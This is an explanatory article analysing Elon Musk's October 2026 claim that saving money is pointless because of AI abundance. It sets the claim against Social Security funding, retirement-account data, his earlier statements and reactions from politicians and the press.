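# Elon Musk's October 2026 claim that saving money is pointless

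## Musk's post of 29 October 2026 and the saving it dismissed

On 29 October 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and is the richest person in the world, wrote on his social network X that there is no point in saving money for the distant future. His reason was that he expects superintelligence to bring abundance. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Abundance is Musk's word for an economy in which AI and robots produce so much that people can have almost any goods and services they want. He had made similar remarks since December 2025, and this one drew a lot of hostile press.

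Musk was replying to a joke by a user with the handle @battleangelviv, who had written about "justifying each of my questionable financial decisions" by the abundance to come. The user added a half-serious warning not to be "totally reckless", since most of it "won't matter in a few years anyway". "Saving money for the distant future is pointless", Musk replied in a single sentence, "with the advent of super intelligent abundance." Dellinger (2026) reproduces both posts in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*.

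Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars*, writes that Musk replied early on Thursday morning. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the IDs in Dellinger's links show that the user posted at 03:29 UTC and Musk replied at 06:04 UTC, just after 2 a.m. in New York. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, in *Elon Musk* (2026), counted more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments after a day.

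Most of the coverage mentioned Musk's fortune alongside the remark, but the figures differ. VnExpress cited Forbes for $916.8 billion at about 30 October. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, gave $924 billion on 29 October as a recent Bloomberg estimate, but her link leads to a Bloomberg newsletter of 11 July, so that number was probably more than three months old. Landymore wrote only that the total was well past $900 billion after SpaceX sold shares to the public, and called Musk a "sometimes-trillionaire". Dellinger called him a trillionaire. Most of the money is in shares, so the total moves with the market, and the $7.2 billion gap between the Forbes and Bloomberg figures is less than 1 percent of it. Musk's wealth has no bearing on whether his forecast is right, but it does mean that he would lose nothing he would notice if it is wrong.

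### Reading the sentence

Musk's post gave no date, only "distant future". He neither adopted nor corrected the user's phrase "a few years". Terzo reported the post as a bet that retirement savings will be unnecessary within 10 to 20 years, but that timeframe comes from a podcast Musk recorded in January. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to do. Americans born in 1960 or later can claim a full public pension at 67, which a person who is 57 in 2026 will reach in 2036 and a person who is 27 will reach in 2066. "Distant" plainly describes 2066 but may not describe 2036.

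Musk also stated no condition in October, writing "with the advent of" rather than "if". IBTimes UK, in *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026), described the claim as conditional on AI delivering the abundance he predicts, a charitable reading that fits some of his earlier remarks. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026), observed that he did not explain his position in any detail.

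Because Musk left out the "if", he has to defend the claim that superintelligent abundance will arrive, and in time for the people he tells today that saving *is* pointless. Almost all of the disagreement is about that claim. The conditional version, that long-term saving will turn out to have been unnecessary if abundance arrives, is close to true by definition, because abundance in his sense means that people can have nearly anything they want.

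"Pointless" is also a strong word. Someone who expects AI to make the country much richer might reasonably cut a retirement contribution from 15 percent of pay to 10, but Musk's wording implies that long-term saving has no value.

But the sentence covers less than some readers may have assumed. Musk did not mention debts, a deposit on a house, or emergency savings, the few months of cash that a household keeps for a lost job or a hospital bill. A reader who empties an emergency fund because of the post is acting on something he did not write. He also did not distinguish between kinds of saving. "Saving money" usually suggests dollars in a bank, but most retirement saving goes into shares and bonds, and a share in a company that builds robots could fare very differently from a bank balance in the economy he describes.

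### Why saving might become pointless

The post contains no mechanism beyond the word "abundance". Musk's other remarks supply at least three, and they do not fit together very well.

One version is that money itself stops mattering. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reported this version in September. According to VnExpress, Musk said on a podcast broadcast on 20 October that conventional money would still exist but lose its importance, and that people would measure value in mass and energy instead. If people can get everything that money buys without paying, a savings balance is useless. But energy would still be scarce in that world, and people would still own power stations. A saver who believed this would have a reason to buy claims on energy, which is a form of saving.

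Another possibility is that prices collapse. VnExpress reports that in June Musk told Peter Diamandis, chair of the XPrize Foundation, that AI and robots would increase output faster than the money supply grows, causing deflation, a sustained fall in the general level of prices. Savings would then be worth more. If prices fell by 90 percent, $100,000 in cash would buy what $1 million buys today. Saving would be unnecessary only in the sense that a small sum would buy a lot, and a person with no savings or income would still be unable to pay even the low prices.

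Another possibility is that the government pays everyone. Musk calls this universal high income, meaning payments large enough to live well on, whereas a universal basic income covers only necessities. InternetUA traces the idea to his reply to the investor Ray Dalio in December 2025. Private savings would keep their value but would duplicate what the state already provided. This forecast is as much political as technical, because a legislature would have to approve the payments, find something to tax, and keep paying for as long as today's workers live.

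A universal income paid in money presupposes that money still matters, so Musk cannot have all of this at full strength. A reader can believe in falling prices and doubt the income, or the reverse. Whichever mechanism is at work, a person who stops saving because of the post is relying on the following:

- AI and robots produce enough. That has to include what old people actually spend money on, such as housing, medical care and help at home, and not only software and manufactured goods.
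- They do it soon enough. Abundance in 2050 leaves a person who retires in 2036 with fourteen years to pay for.
- People who own little get a share of the output, whether through low prices, public payments or some other route. A very rich country can still have poor pensioners.
- The forecast is certain enough to act on. A person who saves and turns out not to need the money has given up some spending along the way. A person who does not save, and turns out to need it, discovers the mistake at an age when earning it back is hard.

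A person can be fairly optimistic about each of these requirements and still give the conclusion only about even odds, because all of them must hold. For illustration, someone might give the output an 80 percent chance, the timing 80 percent if the output comes, and a wide enough distribution 80 percent if both of those hold. The chance of all three is then about 51 percent.

### How Americans pay for old age

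People save for old age because they will still need to spend money after they stop earning it. They also save as a kind of insurance, because they do not know how long they will live or how much care they will need. Economists explain the first motive using marginal utility, the benefit of one more dollar of spending, which shrinks as a person grows richer. A dollar saved in a well-paid year at 45 therefore does more good in an unpaid year at 75, when the person has less money.

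The same reasoning is the best support for Musk's claim. If a person will be far richer at 75 than at 45, saving moves money from a time when they need it to a time when they do not. By the logic of retirement saving, then, whether his conclusion holds depends on how well off people will be when they are old and how sure they can be of it.

Savings also compound over time. At a real return (what savings earn after subtracting inflation) of 4 percent a year, a dollar saved at 27 grows to $4.80 by age 67, while a dollar saved at 57 grows to only $1.48. Compounding adds the most to money saved for the distant future, but that money is also the most exposed to whatever changes AI brings in the meantime.

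Social Security, the public pension, is the foundation of retirement income in the United States. Today's workers pay a tax on their wages, and the government passes most of the money on to today's retirees. None of it goes into a personal savings account for the worker. The Social Security and Medicare Boards of Trustees report in *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) that employees and employers each pay 6.2 percent of wages, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026. Most of this tax goes into a trust fund for retirees and the survivors of dead workers, and the rest goes into a separate fund for disabled workers. Payroll taxes supplied about 91 percent of the retirement fund's income in 2025, and 62.3 million people were drawing benefits from it at the end of that year.

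The average benefit is modest. Terzo put it at $2,095 a month for a retired worker, or $25,140 a year. The Social Security Administration's *Monthly Statistical Snapshot, July 2026* (2026) reports a slightly lower average of $2,085.98 across 54.8 million retired workers, and Kiplinger's *The Average Monthly Social Security Check* (2026) gives the agency's August figure as $2,087.52. These figures don't conflict with Terzo's, because the average rises from month to month. The agency explains that new retirees tend to have higher benefits than the people leaving the rolls. Each autumn it estimates the December average, and Terzo's number looks like that estimate. His number also fits the coming year's increase, since 3.6 percent of $2,095 is about $75 a month, the average increase given in the agency's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The increase follows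 consumer prices, so it protects retirees against inflation without making them better off.

Most retirees pay a premium for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The standard premium for coverage of doctors' services is $202.90 a month in 2026, which leaves $1,892 of the average benefit for rent, food and everything else. Terzo also reports that 66 percent of retirees call Social Security their primary source of income, while only 36 percent of workers expect it to be a major source for them. Many workers therefore expect to rely more on savings than most of today's retirees do.

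Social Security also has a funding gap. The retirement fund paid out $200 billion more than it took in during 2025, and covered the difference from its reserves, which were about $2.3 trillion at the end of the year. The Trustees expect those reserves to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. Workers would still pay the tax, but the fund could then pay only what came in, which the Trustees put at 78 percent of scheduled benefits, falling to 62 percent by 2100. In today's money, a 22 percent cut would lower the average monthly benefit from $2,095 to about $1,634.

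Some reports give 2034 and a 17 percent cut. Those figures are for the retirement and disability funds combined, and combining them would require a change in the law.

Congress can prevent the cut, as it did in 1983, when it passed a rescue a few months before the fund would have run short. Waiting would require larger changes, though. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Social Security* (2026) that raising the payroll tax by 4.25 percentage points immediately would keep the combined programme solvent for 75 years. If Congress waits until 2034, the rise would have to be 4.90 points. The alternative is to cut everyone's benefits by 25.2 percent now or 28.5 percent in 2034.

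Lichtenberg (2026), in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts*, describes a June hearing at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised senators that senior citizens would face neither higher taxes nor lower benefits, and offered faster economic growth as the answer. Musk is also counting on growth, but of a different kind. Bessent told the senators that more people in better-paid jobs would put more into the trust fund. If AI raises output by replacing workers, the wages that Social Security taxes could shrink even as the country grows richer, and Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

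The Social Security Board of Trustees has not built anything like Musk's forecast into its projection. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) raised the assumed growth of output per hour worked by only 0.05 percentage points a year through 2035. The 2032 date therefore assumes no AI boom. This is not evidence against a boom, but a person without savings would be worst off if the boom did not happen.

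On top of Social Security, many Americans have a 401(k), a retirement account held through an employer. The worker chooses what percentage of pay the employer deposits in the account and how to invest it, usually in stock and bond funds. Many employers match contributions, often adding 50 cents or a dollar for each dollar the worker puts in, up to a few percent of pay. In a traditional 401(k), the worker pays income tax only on withdrawal, and withdrawing before age 59½ usually incurs a 10 percent penalty as well. A worker who stops contributing loses any matching money immediately, whatever happens with AI later.

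The Federal Reserve found in its 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances that about 54 percent of families had a retirement account, and that the median balance among those families was roughly $87,000. Among those headed by someone aged 55 to 64, the median was $185,000. A common rule of thumb is to withdraw 4 percent in the first year of retirement, which on $185,000 comes to about $617 a month. A single retiree on the average Social Security benefit would need three quarters of that to replace the projected cut in benefits.

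## What Musk had said about saving and money since December 2025

Musk had talked about the end of saving or of money at least nine times in the eleven months before the October post. Only two of those remarks were about saving: a reply to the investor Ray Dalio in December 2025 and retirement advice in a podcast released in January. The others were about money, prices or government payments. Reporters often quote all these remarks interchangeably, which makes his position look more settled than it is.

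### The argument from labour

Musk's fullest explanation of his reasoning came out just before December, on 30 November 2025, when the Indian stockbroker Nikhil Kamath released an interview with him on the podcast People by WTF. Kamath asked what money would become, and Musk replied that in the long term "money disappears as a concept", according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025).

Musk thinks of money as a database for directing other people's work. He said a trillion dollars would be no use to him on a desert island because there would be nobody to hire. On this view, if AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, there is no human labour left to direct and money has no purpose. He hedged even then, saying he was not sure that money would still exist.

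But money also determines who gets the things that more labour can't produce. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, asked who would get the larger home in the better location. Musk partly allowed for scarcity by saying that energy would remain a currency, since no government can legislate it into existence. Kamath objected that solar-powered satellites would make energy free and abundant too, so it could not store wealth. Musk answered that people can't really store wealth anyway, and can only accumulate numbers that get other people to do things. That is close to an argument against saving in general, but people save for retirement in large part to pay others to cook, drive and change dressings, so the argument works only if robots do those jobs.

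As Royle noted, Musk set no date for the end of money, but he did give timeframes for two related changes. He said work would become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and that within about three years the output of goods and services would be growing faster than the money supply, which he expects to cause deflation. He also described a milestone that readers could watch for, which most of his later remarks do not offer. He said AI and robots will decouple from the monetary system once they can mine materials and make the chips and solar panels needed for more AI and robots.

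At this stage he was not telling anyone to stop saving. Earlier in the same conversation he had told Kamath that long-term investors should buy shares in companies with good products and a good team, and not worry about daily fluctuations. When Kamath showed him a tattoo that read "delay gratification", Musk called it good advice.

### Trump accounts

Musk applied the idea to saving a few weeks later, in a reply on X about Trump accounts. Congress created these investment accounts for American children in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents sign up. Families, employers and donors can add more. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a return of 4 percent a year after inflation, the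 government's $1,000 would grow to about $2,000 by age 18 and, if nobody withdrew it, to about $13,800 by age 67.

Dalio had announced that he would follow the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan in donating to the accounts. Musk called the Dells' donation a nice gesture, but wrote that there would be universal high income and "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money" (quoted in Fox Business, *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*).

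The reply contains no "if" and no date, so October was not the first time Musk left out the condition. The October post didn't specify whether "saving money" includes shares, but the reply suggests that it does, because Trump accounts hold shares and Musk thought they would be unnecessary. A child born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044, so he was already talking about the distant future.

### The retirement advice on Moonshots

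The best-known statement comes from Moonshots, the podcast that Peter Diamandis presents with Dave Blundin. The episode came out on 6 January 2026, but they must have recorded it in the second half of December, the same month as the reply to Dalio. Diamandis cites a survey from mid-December in the episode, and Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* quotes a remark from it in which Musk refers to 2026 as "next year".

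Diamandis had asked who could buy everything the machines produced, and whether the government would tax company profits and pay the money out. Musk didn't answer, but offered a "side recommendation" not to worry about squirreling money away for retirement.

Journalists and transcribers punctuate the next few words differently, which changes the meaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, has Musk telling people not to worry about "retirement in 10 or 20 years", which would be advice for people now aged about 47 to 57. The transcript by The Singju Post (2026) ends the sentence at "retirement" and begins a new one, "In like 10 or 20 years it won't matter." That is a forecast about roughly 2036 to 2046, and it applies to everybody. Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, reads the words as advice not to worry about building up savings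 over the next 10 or 20 years, and adds that Musk gave no date for when saving would become unnecessary.

The forecast reading seems the most likely, because Musk had told Kamath that work would become optional in 10 to 20 years. On that reading, someone who retires in 2036 could still have up to ten years of ordinary bills to pay before abundance arrives.

Musk said saving for retirement would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". Taken literally, "any" is much too broad, because the conversation had covered solar satellites, universities and ageing, and some of what was said would make saving *more* important if it alone came true. For instance, Diamandis mentioned a prediction that human lifespans would double within ten years, and Musk expected at least a significant increase. A person who lives to 110 without cheap robots needs far more savings than one who dies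 at 85. Musk presumably meant his central forecast that, in what he called a "benign scenario", there would be more digital intelligence than all human intelligence combined and more humanoid robots than people.

Musk acknowledged that he had not worked all of this out. When Diamandis asked how universal high income would work, Musk called it a good question and said he was open to ideas. His best guess was that prices would drop. He expected a bumpy transition, with social unrest and immense prosperity at the same time, and thought AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs. Someone who loses an office job in that transition will need savings to get through it, whatever the world looks like in 2046. Moments after Musk gave the retirement advice, Blundin remarked that nobody could predict how things would unfold, and Musk agreed that he didn't know.

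Most of the coverage left out a brief exchange in the transcript. Diamandis began a sentence with "Either we're not going to be here", and Musk completed it by saying that otherwise you won't need to save. They covered extinction and abundance, but skipped the future that retirement savings are mostly for, in which people survive and AI improves many things but pensioners still have rent to pay.

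According to Fox Business, Musk told a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 that there was an 80 percent chance of a future in which nobody needs a job and everyone has what they need. In the bad scenario, he said, "all bets are off". He attached no probability to the retirement advice. If he still held his 2024 view, he was telling people not to save while believing there was a one in five chance that this future would not arrive.

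### Government payments, falling prices and a date

Musk returned to Moonshots in an episode dated 17 March 2026. According to StationLM's summary, he forecast that the economy could grow tenfold in ten years, which works out to about 26 percent a year, and that money might become irrelevant because output would far exceed the money supply. The summary's details may be unreliable, since it also has him predicting in 2026 that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2024.

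In April Musk wrote on X that payments from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, Pavithran reports. He has also argued that rising productivity could stop such payments from causing inflation. His emphasis had changed since January, when he agreed with Diamandis that universal high income was not about taxation and redistribution. The two positions are compatible if the government creates the money instead of taxing anyone for it, and Musk had predicted in January that governments would push to increase the money supply faster because output would be growing so quickly. But as Pavithran points out, it is unclear how governments would fund the payments or how large they would be.

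By June 2026, Musk was again saying that money would become irrelevant. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune on 12 June that Diamandis had posted a clip of a new conversation with Musk the day before. In that conversation, Musk forecast deflation and, according to VnExpress, concluded that people would no longer need money. Pavithran quotes him as telling Diamandis that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". Fox Business quotes almost the same words from November 2025, so either Musk repeated himself or the quotation has been attributed to the wrong occasion.

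SpaceX shares began trading on the day Rogelberg's article appeared. Anyone who bought them to hold for decades was saving for the distant future and relying on the profits being worth something when they came.

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, raised much the same problem in a July interview. She said that people buy Musk's shares because they expect him to make money, and asked how he would do it. Musk replied, "Money won't matter in 2036" (recording by The Economist). *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Musk's reasoning: people want money only for goods and services, and machines will produce more of both than anyone could consume.

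Musk's July prediction of 2036 is the only one of these statements that names a single year, and it is the easiest to test. That year is the early end of the range he gave on Moonshots, so he had dropped the later dates. Pavithran reports that in the July interview Musk also expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within around five years, or by about 2031. On Moonshots he had been confident that this would happen by 2030. The July dates would leave the world about five years after AI passes that point to build enough robots, homes and clinics for money to stop mattering.

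### September to December 2026

In an interview that the state-owned broadcaster China Media Group released on 26 September, Musk predicted "effectively universal high income", then said it wasn't clear to him that money would even matter, as Fore reported. The word "effectively" is new. It suggests that people might live as if they had a high income without anyone paying them one, which would bring the idea back to the falling prices he described in January. He gave no date for either prediction, though he expected a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. He said robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one.

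Musk's one long interview in October was with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on Isaacson's podcast, The Builders. Allen (2026) previewed it on 17 October in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, and the episode came out on 20 October, nine days before the post about saving. VnExpress covered the same interview, reporting that Musk said conventional money would survive but lose its importance.

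Musk told Isaacson that only AI and robots could solve the national debt: "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there." He was talking about cuts to government spending, which he had tried to make as head of the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, and said nothing there about households. iProUP's *Elon Musk dice que ahorrar para la jubilación no tiene sentido* (2026) nonetheless presents the remark as an extension of his views on retirement saving.

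The debt matters to the argument because Musk had said on Moonshots that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots. So in his view, if abundance doesn't arrive, the government may be unable to keep its promises, including Social Security. Someone who believed him about both outcomes would have good reason to save in case of bankruptcy, though perhaps not in dollars or government bonds.

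iProUP's article appeared on 13 November and quoted nothing from Musk more recent than the October post. On 7 December two Greek outlets reported further remarks. bankingnews.gr's *«Βόμβα» Musk* (2026) has him warning again of American bankruptcy, with superintelligence as the only rescue, and predicting that energy will replace the dollar. HuffPost Greece reported that he discussed a future without traditional money. Both themes go back to the Kamath interview, and neither answers the people who objected to the October post.

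### The statements compared

| Date | Where | What he claimed | Condition | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2025 | People by WTF | Money "disappears as a concept"; energy is the real currency | AI and robots can satisfy all human needs | "Long term"; work optional in under 20 years |
| Dec 2025 | X, reply to Dalio | No poverty, "no need to save money", universal high income | None | None |
| 6 Jan 2026 | Moonshots | Saving for retirement will be irrelevant | "If any of the things that we've said are true" | 10 or 20 years |
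| 17 Mar 2026 | Moonshots | Tenfold economic growth; money possibly irrelevant | AI and robots drive the growth | 10 years |
| Apr 2026 | X | Federal payments are the best answer to AI unemployment | AI puts people out of work | None reported |
| Jun 2026 | Conversation with Diamandis | Prices fall and people stop needing money | Output outruns the money supply | "At some point" |
| Jul 2026 | The Economist | "Money won't matter" | None | 2036 |
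| 26 Sep 2026 | China Media Group | "Effectively universal high income"; money may not matter | None, but hedged | None |
| 20 Oct 2026 | The Builders | Money survives but loses its importance | None reported | None reported |
| 29 Oct 2026 | X, reply to a user | Long-term saving is "pointless" | None | "Distant future" |
| 7 Dec 2026 (reported) | Greek press | Energy replaces the dollar | None reported | None reported |

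Musk's core forecast hardly changed in a year. He consistently expected AI and robots to produce more than people can use, and usually expected prices to fall as a result. He also mentioned energy as the future currency at both the start and the end of the period.

The dates are much less consistent, and they don't show Musk growing steadily more confident. His time frames included "long term", then "10 or 20 years", then "2036", but he went back to giving no date in September, and "distant future" in October is vaguer than anything he had said on Moonshots. A reader who wants a timetable for the October post has to take one from an earlier interview, as Terzo did.

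Musk probably left the condition out of his October post more because of the format than because he had changed his mind. Within the same month, he told Dalio without qualification that nobody would need to save, and told Diamandis the same thing with an "if". His two unqualified statements about saving are both short replies on X, while the qualifications appear in interviews that run for an hour or more. The exception is his interview with The Economist, where he had time to include the condition but didn't. It is therefore reasonable to assume the January condition still applies to the October post, as IBTimes UK did. But that condition covered only the technology, not who would own the machines or how a person with no income would get what the machines made.

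### Whether money disappears or the government hands it out

Musk has given incompatible answers on that last point, seemingly depending on the question. When the subject is unemployment, he proposes payments, but when an interviewer asks about money or profits, he predicts that money will stop mattering. In September he gave both answers in consecutive sentences.

A government payment is useful only if people still accept money. In a world without money, either nobody would need to be paid or something else would decide who gets what. So the two forecasts need different evidence. A bill in Congress with an amount and a starting date would be evidence that universal high income is coming, while evidence for the end of money would be landlords and hospitals that no longer charge.

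They also treat savers differently. Suppose two people retire in the same year, one with $300,000 and the other with nothing. If money has disappeared, they are in the same position, and the saver gave up some holidays for no reason. If the government instead pays each of them $5,000 a month, the saver can draw about another $1,000 a month under the 4 percent rule, so she has a fifth more to spend. She may not need the extra money for anything that robots make cheaply, but she can outbid him if they both want the same flat near their grandchildren, or a human nurse. And if the payments start five years late, her $300,000 covers $5,000 a month for those five years, while he has to live on Social Security.

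The two scenarios would also affect debt differently. A mortgage wouldn't matter if banks had no use for money. But if people received payments and prices fell, borrowers would still owe the same number of dollars, each worth more than when they signed.

A currency based on energy would not end saving, because kilowatt-hours that people accept as payment are money.

Musk's answers could describe two stages, with payments supporting people while AI takes their jobs and money fading away later, once machines can make nearly everything. He has not set out this sequence himself, but it fits the bumpy transition he described to Diamandis and is probably the most coherent version of his view. Even so, saving would not be pointless for anyone who retires during the first stage. They would depend on the size of the payments and how long the stage lasted, and Musk has not given a figure for either.

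## How the public, the press and politicians responded

Musk's remarks drew two rounds of replies in the second half of 2026. In late July, politicians argued about his earlier predictions after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent endorsed them on television. In October and November, the replies to his new post came mostly from X users and journalists. The word "delusional" appears in both rounds, first in headlines about senators and later in an article in which Landymore accuses Musk of "delusional optimism about AI". The senators spoke three months before the October post, so they were not responding to it.

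Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, had objected even earlier, when Musk told Ray Dalio that nobody would need to save. Common Dreams reported that Sanders was incredulous about how such a future would come about.

### July: Bessent and the senators

On 27 July the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Bessent whether he shared Musk's view that AI would make people too rich to need a retirement fund. Bessent said he did, "but I think I would change the timeline". According to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026), he then praised Musk's record as an inventor and investor, called him "normally early", and said Americans were building an economy "that we can't even imagine".

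"Normally early" implies that Bessent expects abundance later than Musk does, though he gave no date of his own. Musk had just told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036. Bessent's concession matters to savers, because each year of delay is another year of retirement they have to pay for in the ordinary way. Abundance would also arrive long after 2032, when Social Security's retirement fund is expected to run short. As Treasury Secretary, Bessent is the fund's managing trustee.

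Bessent also told Hannity that a quarter of the jobs that exist in 2026 did not exist in 2000. That is a reason to expect new work to replace old work, whereas Musk predicts work will become optional. If Bessent is right about jobs, people in the 2040s will still live on wages and need something to live on when the wages stop. His department is paying into Trump accounts for newborns, who generally can't withdraw the money until the 2040s.

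Matt Laslo, a reporter for the left-leaning news site Raw Story, then asked for reactions at the Capitol. Raw Story's *'Delusional'* (2026) reports that he found no senator who agreed with Musk. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said he "would recommend that Americans still plan for retirement" and use their retirement accounts to do it. John Boozman, an Arkansas Republican, said he didn't have a clue what Musk and Bessent were talking about.

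Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often criticizes technology companies, laughed. "I'd just be satisfied if it didn't take all the jobs," he said. He would welcome new jobs and higher wages, but he told Laslo he had seen no evidence of them. Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner are sponsoring a bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, to collect data on the jobs that AI creates and destroys.

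IBTimes UK's *'That's Delusional'* (2026) described the scepticism as bipartisan and said lawmakers were urging people to keep saving. The scepticism was broad but shallow. Laslo was catching senators in corridors and lifts, and Boozman did not know what the claim was, while Ricketts had not seen the details. The senators' answers show that Bessent's view had little visible support in the Senate, which matters because Congress would have to pass any universal high income. But the senators made almost no argument about what AI will do. Hawley came closest by asking, in effect, what happens to workers before the abundance arrives.

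Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was at the Capitol that week to meet senators. "I don't think that's right," he told Raw Story. Altman has a commercial interest in high hopes for AI, so his disagreement is more informative than a sceptic's. But he is also a rival of Musk, with whom he co-founded OpenAI, and in his short answer he did not say whether he doubted Musk's prediction of abundance, its timing or the advice against saving.

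Senator Bernie Sanders argued that if money won't matter by 2036, as Musk predicted, Musk should support a 5 percent wealth tax. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Challenges Elon Musk's 'Money Won't Matter' Claim* (2026) adds that Sanders also wanted public ownership in technology ventures. In March, Sanders' *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth* (2026) had already announced a bill, co-sponsored by Representative Ro Khanna of California, to tax the country's 938 billionaires every year. According to Gioino's *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%*, Sanders expects the bill to raise $4.4 trillion in ten years and would spend part of the first year's revenue on a $3,000 payment to every American in a household earning $150,000 or less.

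Musk would owe about $46 billion in the first year, based on the Forbes figure of $916.8 billion for his fortune. If his fortune did not otherwise change, ten annual payments would leave him with about $549 billion in 2036. He would not have to live any differently, and by his own forecast the $368 billion he had paid would be worthless by then.

In a 2023 post that Gioino quotes, Musk argued against taxing billionaires, saying that even a 100 percent tax "barely makes a dent in the national debt". The 938 billionaires own about $8.2 trillion and the debt is about $40 trillion, so confiscating all their wealth would pay off roughly a fifth of it. Musk's point about the debt is fair, but Sanders doesn't propose to use the money to pay it off.

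### October: X users and the press

VnExpress described the replies to the October post as divided, but both replies it quoted were critical. A user called The Data Lens told Musk that he could say this because he had money, and that people without money could not. A user called Wendy, who said she used to teach secondary school, wished he would stop talking about it. She wrote that children would hear only that they didn't need to work hard or make any effort.

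The teacher's objection concerns the remark's effect on people who hear it, and it would stand even if Musk turned out to be right about 2036. A pupil who is 15 now will be 25 that year. If she stops working at school, she will have lost little if abundance arrives on time, but otherwise she will be looking for a job without qualifications, in a labour market that AI may already have made worse. Musk's post did not mention school or work, but he has often said that work will become optional, and a teenager could reasonably connect the two. It is not known whether many teenagers do, and Wendy was expressing a fear, not describing something she had seen.

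The Data Lens's complaint is weaker than it sounds, because rich people do not generally think that saving is pointless. Raw Story notes that 73 of the 100 senators are worth more than a million dollars, and it could not find one who agreed with Musk. Ricketts, who told people to keep using their retirement accounts, has declared personal wealth of up to $293 million. A large fortune therefore doesn't explain Musk's opinion, although it makes the opinion safe for him to hold.

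Terzo answered the post with a retiree's budget. She described an online forum where someone had asked where people manage to live on Social Security alone. One of the first replies was that a person with a paid-off house isn't really living on Social Security alone. The house is a form of saving too, because the owner spent decades paying for it and now pays no rent. Terzo's budget gives an idea of how people without savings would live if Musk is wrong, but it does not refute him, because he was writing about the distant future.

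Terzo also pointed out that a person who claims Social Security at 62 instead of 70 can lose $1,080 a month for life. Waiting is a form of saving, since she gives up income in her sixties to have more in her eighties. Someone who believed Musk would claim at 62, and if the abundance he predicted didn't arrive, she would have almost $13,000 a year less in old age.

Coverage abroad was often calmer. In Gulf News, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, Pavithran explained Musk's reasoning at some length and told readers not to treat it as a reason to stop saving. She asked who would own the machines and how people would share energy and land. Unlike most of the American criticism, those questions bear directly on whether the claim is true. InternetUA reported the post neutrally but repeated Futurism's reminder that Musk makes loud promises and does not always keep them.

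The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus compared Musk's attitude to that of technology enthusiasts who smoke happily because they expect AI to cure cancer soon. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk szerint teljesen felesleges félrerakni a pénzünket* (2026) adds that Musk doesn't smoke and is still adding to his savings. The comparison works because the smoker and the non-saver both accept a known harm in the hope of a rescue that may come late. It is less apt for young people, since a 27-year-old who stops saving for three years has time, unlike a 60-year-old, to make up most of the difference later.

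By 2 November, seven financial and technology experts had also advised workers to keep planning for retirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026). Far fewer organised groups and elected officials appear in coverage of the October post than in July's coverage. The articles by Dellinger, Pavithran, PCWPlus and InternetUA quote no politician, trade union or pensioners' group on the post. They also quote nobody who defends it, so Bessent's qualified agreement in July remains the most prominent support for Musk's view.

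### The charge of hypocrisy

The most common accusation in the American press was that Musk does not follow his own advice. Landymore called the post a feat of hypocrisy and wrote that Musk could spend $100 million a day for twenty years and still not come close to using up his fortune. That is only partly right, because twenty years of such spending would total about $730 billion, four fifths of the Forbes figure. But if the fortune earned 4 percent a year after inflation, it would bring in $36.7 billion annually, more than the $36.5 billion spent, and would never shrink.

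Dellinger asked whether Musk behaves like someone who believes that abundance is coming. One of his examples is Musk's court fight to keep a 2018 Tesla pay deal, once valued at $56 billion, that Dellinger puts at $139 billion. Musk won on appeal on 19 December 2025, according to a Reuters report that Dellinger links to. In the same month, Musk told Dalio that there would be no need to save money.

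Musk could defend the deal on the grounds that it pays him in Tesla shares, which carry votes. If he thinks that robots will end scarcity and that Tesla will build them, he has good reason to want control of the company even if he expects its dividends to be worthless one day. The same defence would cover his refusal to back Sanders' tax, which he might have to pay by selling shares. But if owning the companies that make the robots is worth a long court case to Musk, owning a small piece of them is probably worth something to a nurse with a 401(k). His behaviour is consistent with a belief in abundance, but much less so with the belief that long-term saving has no value.

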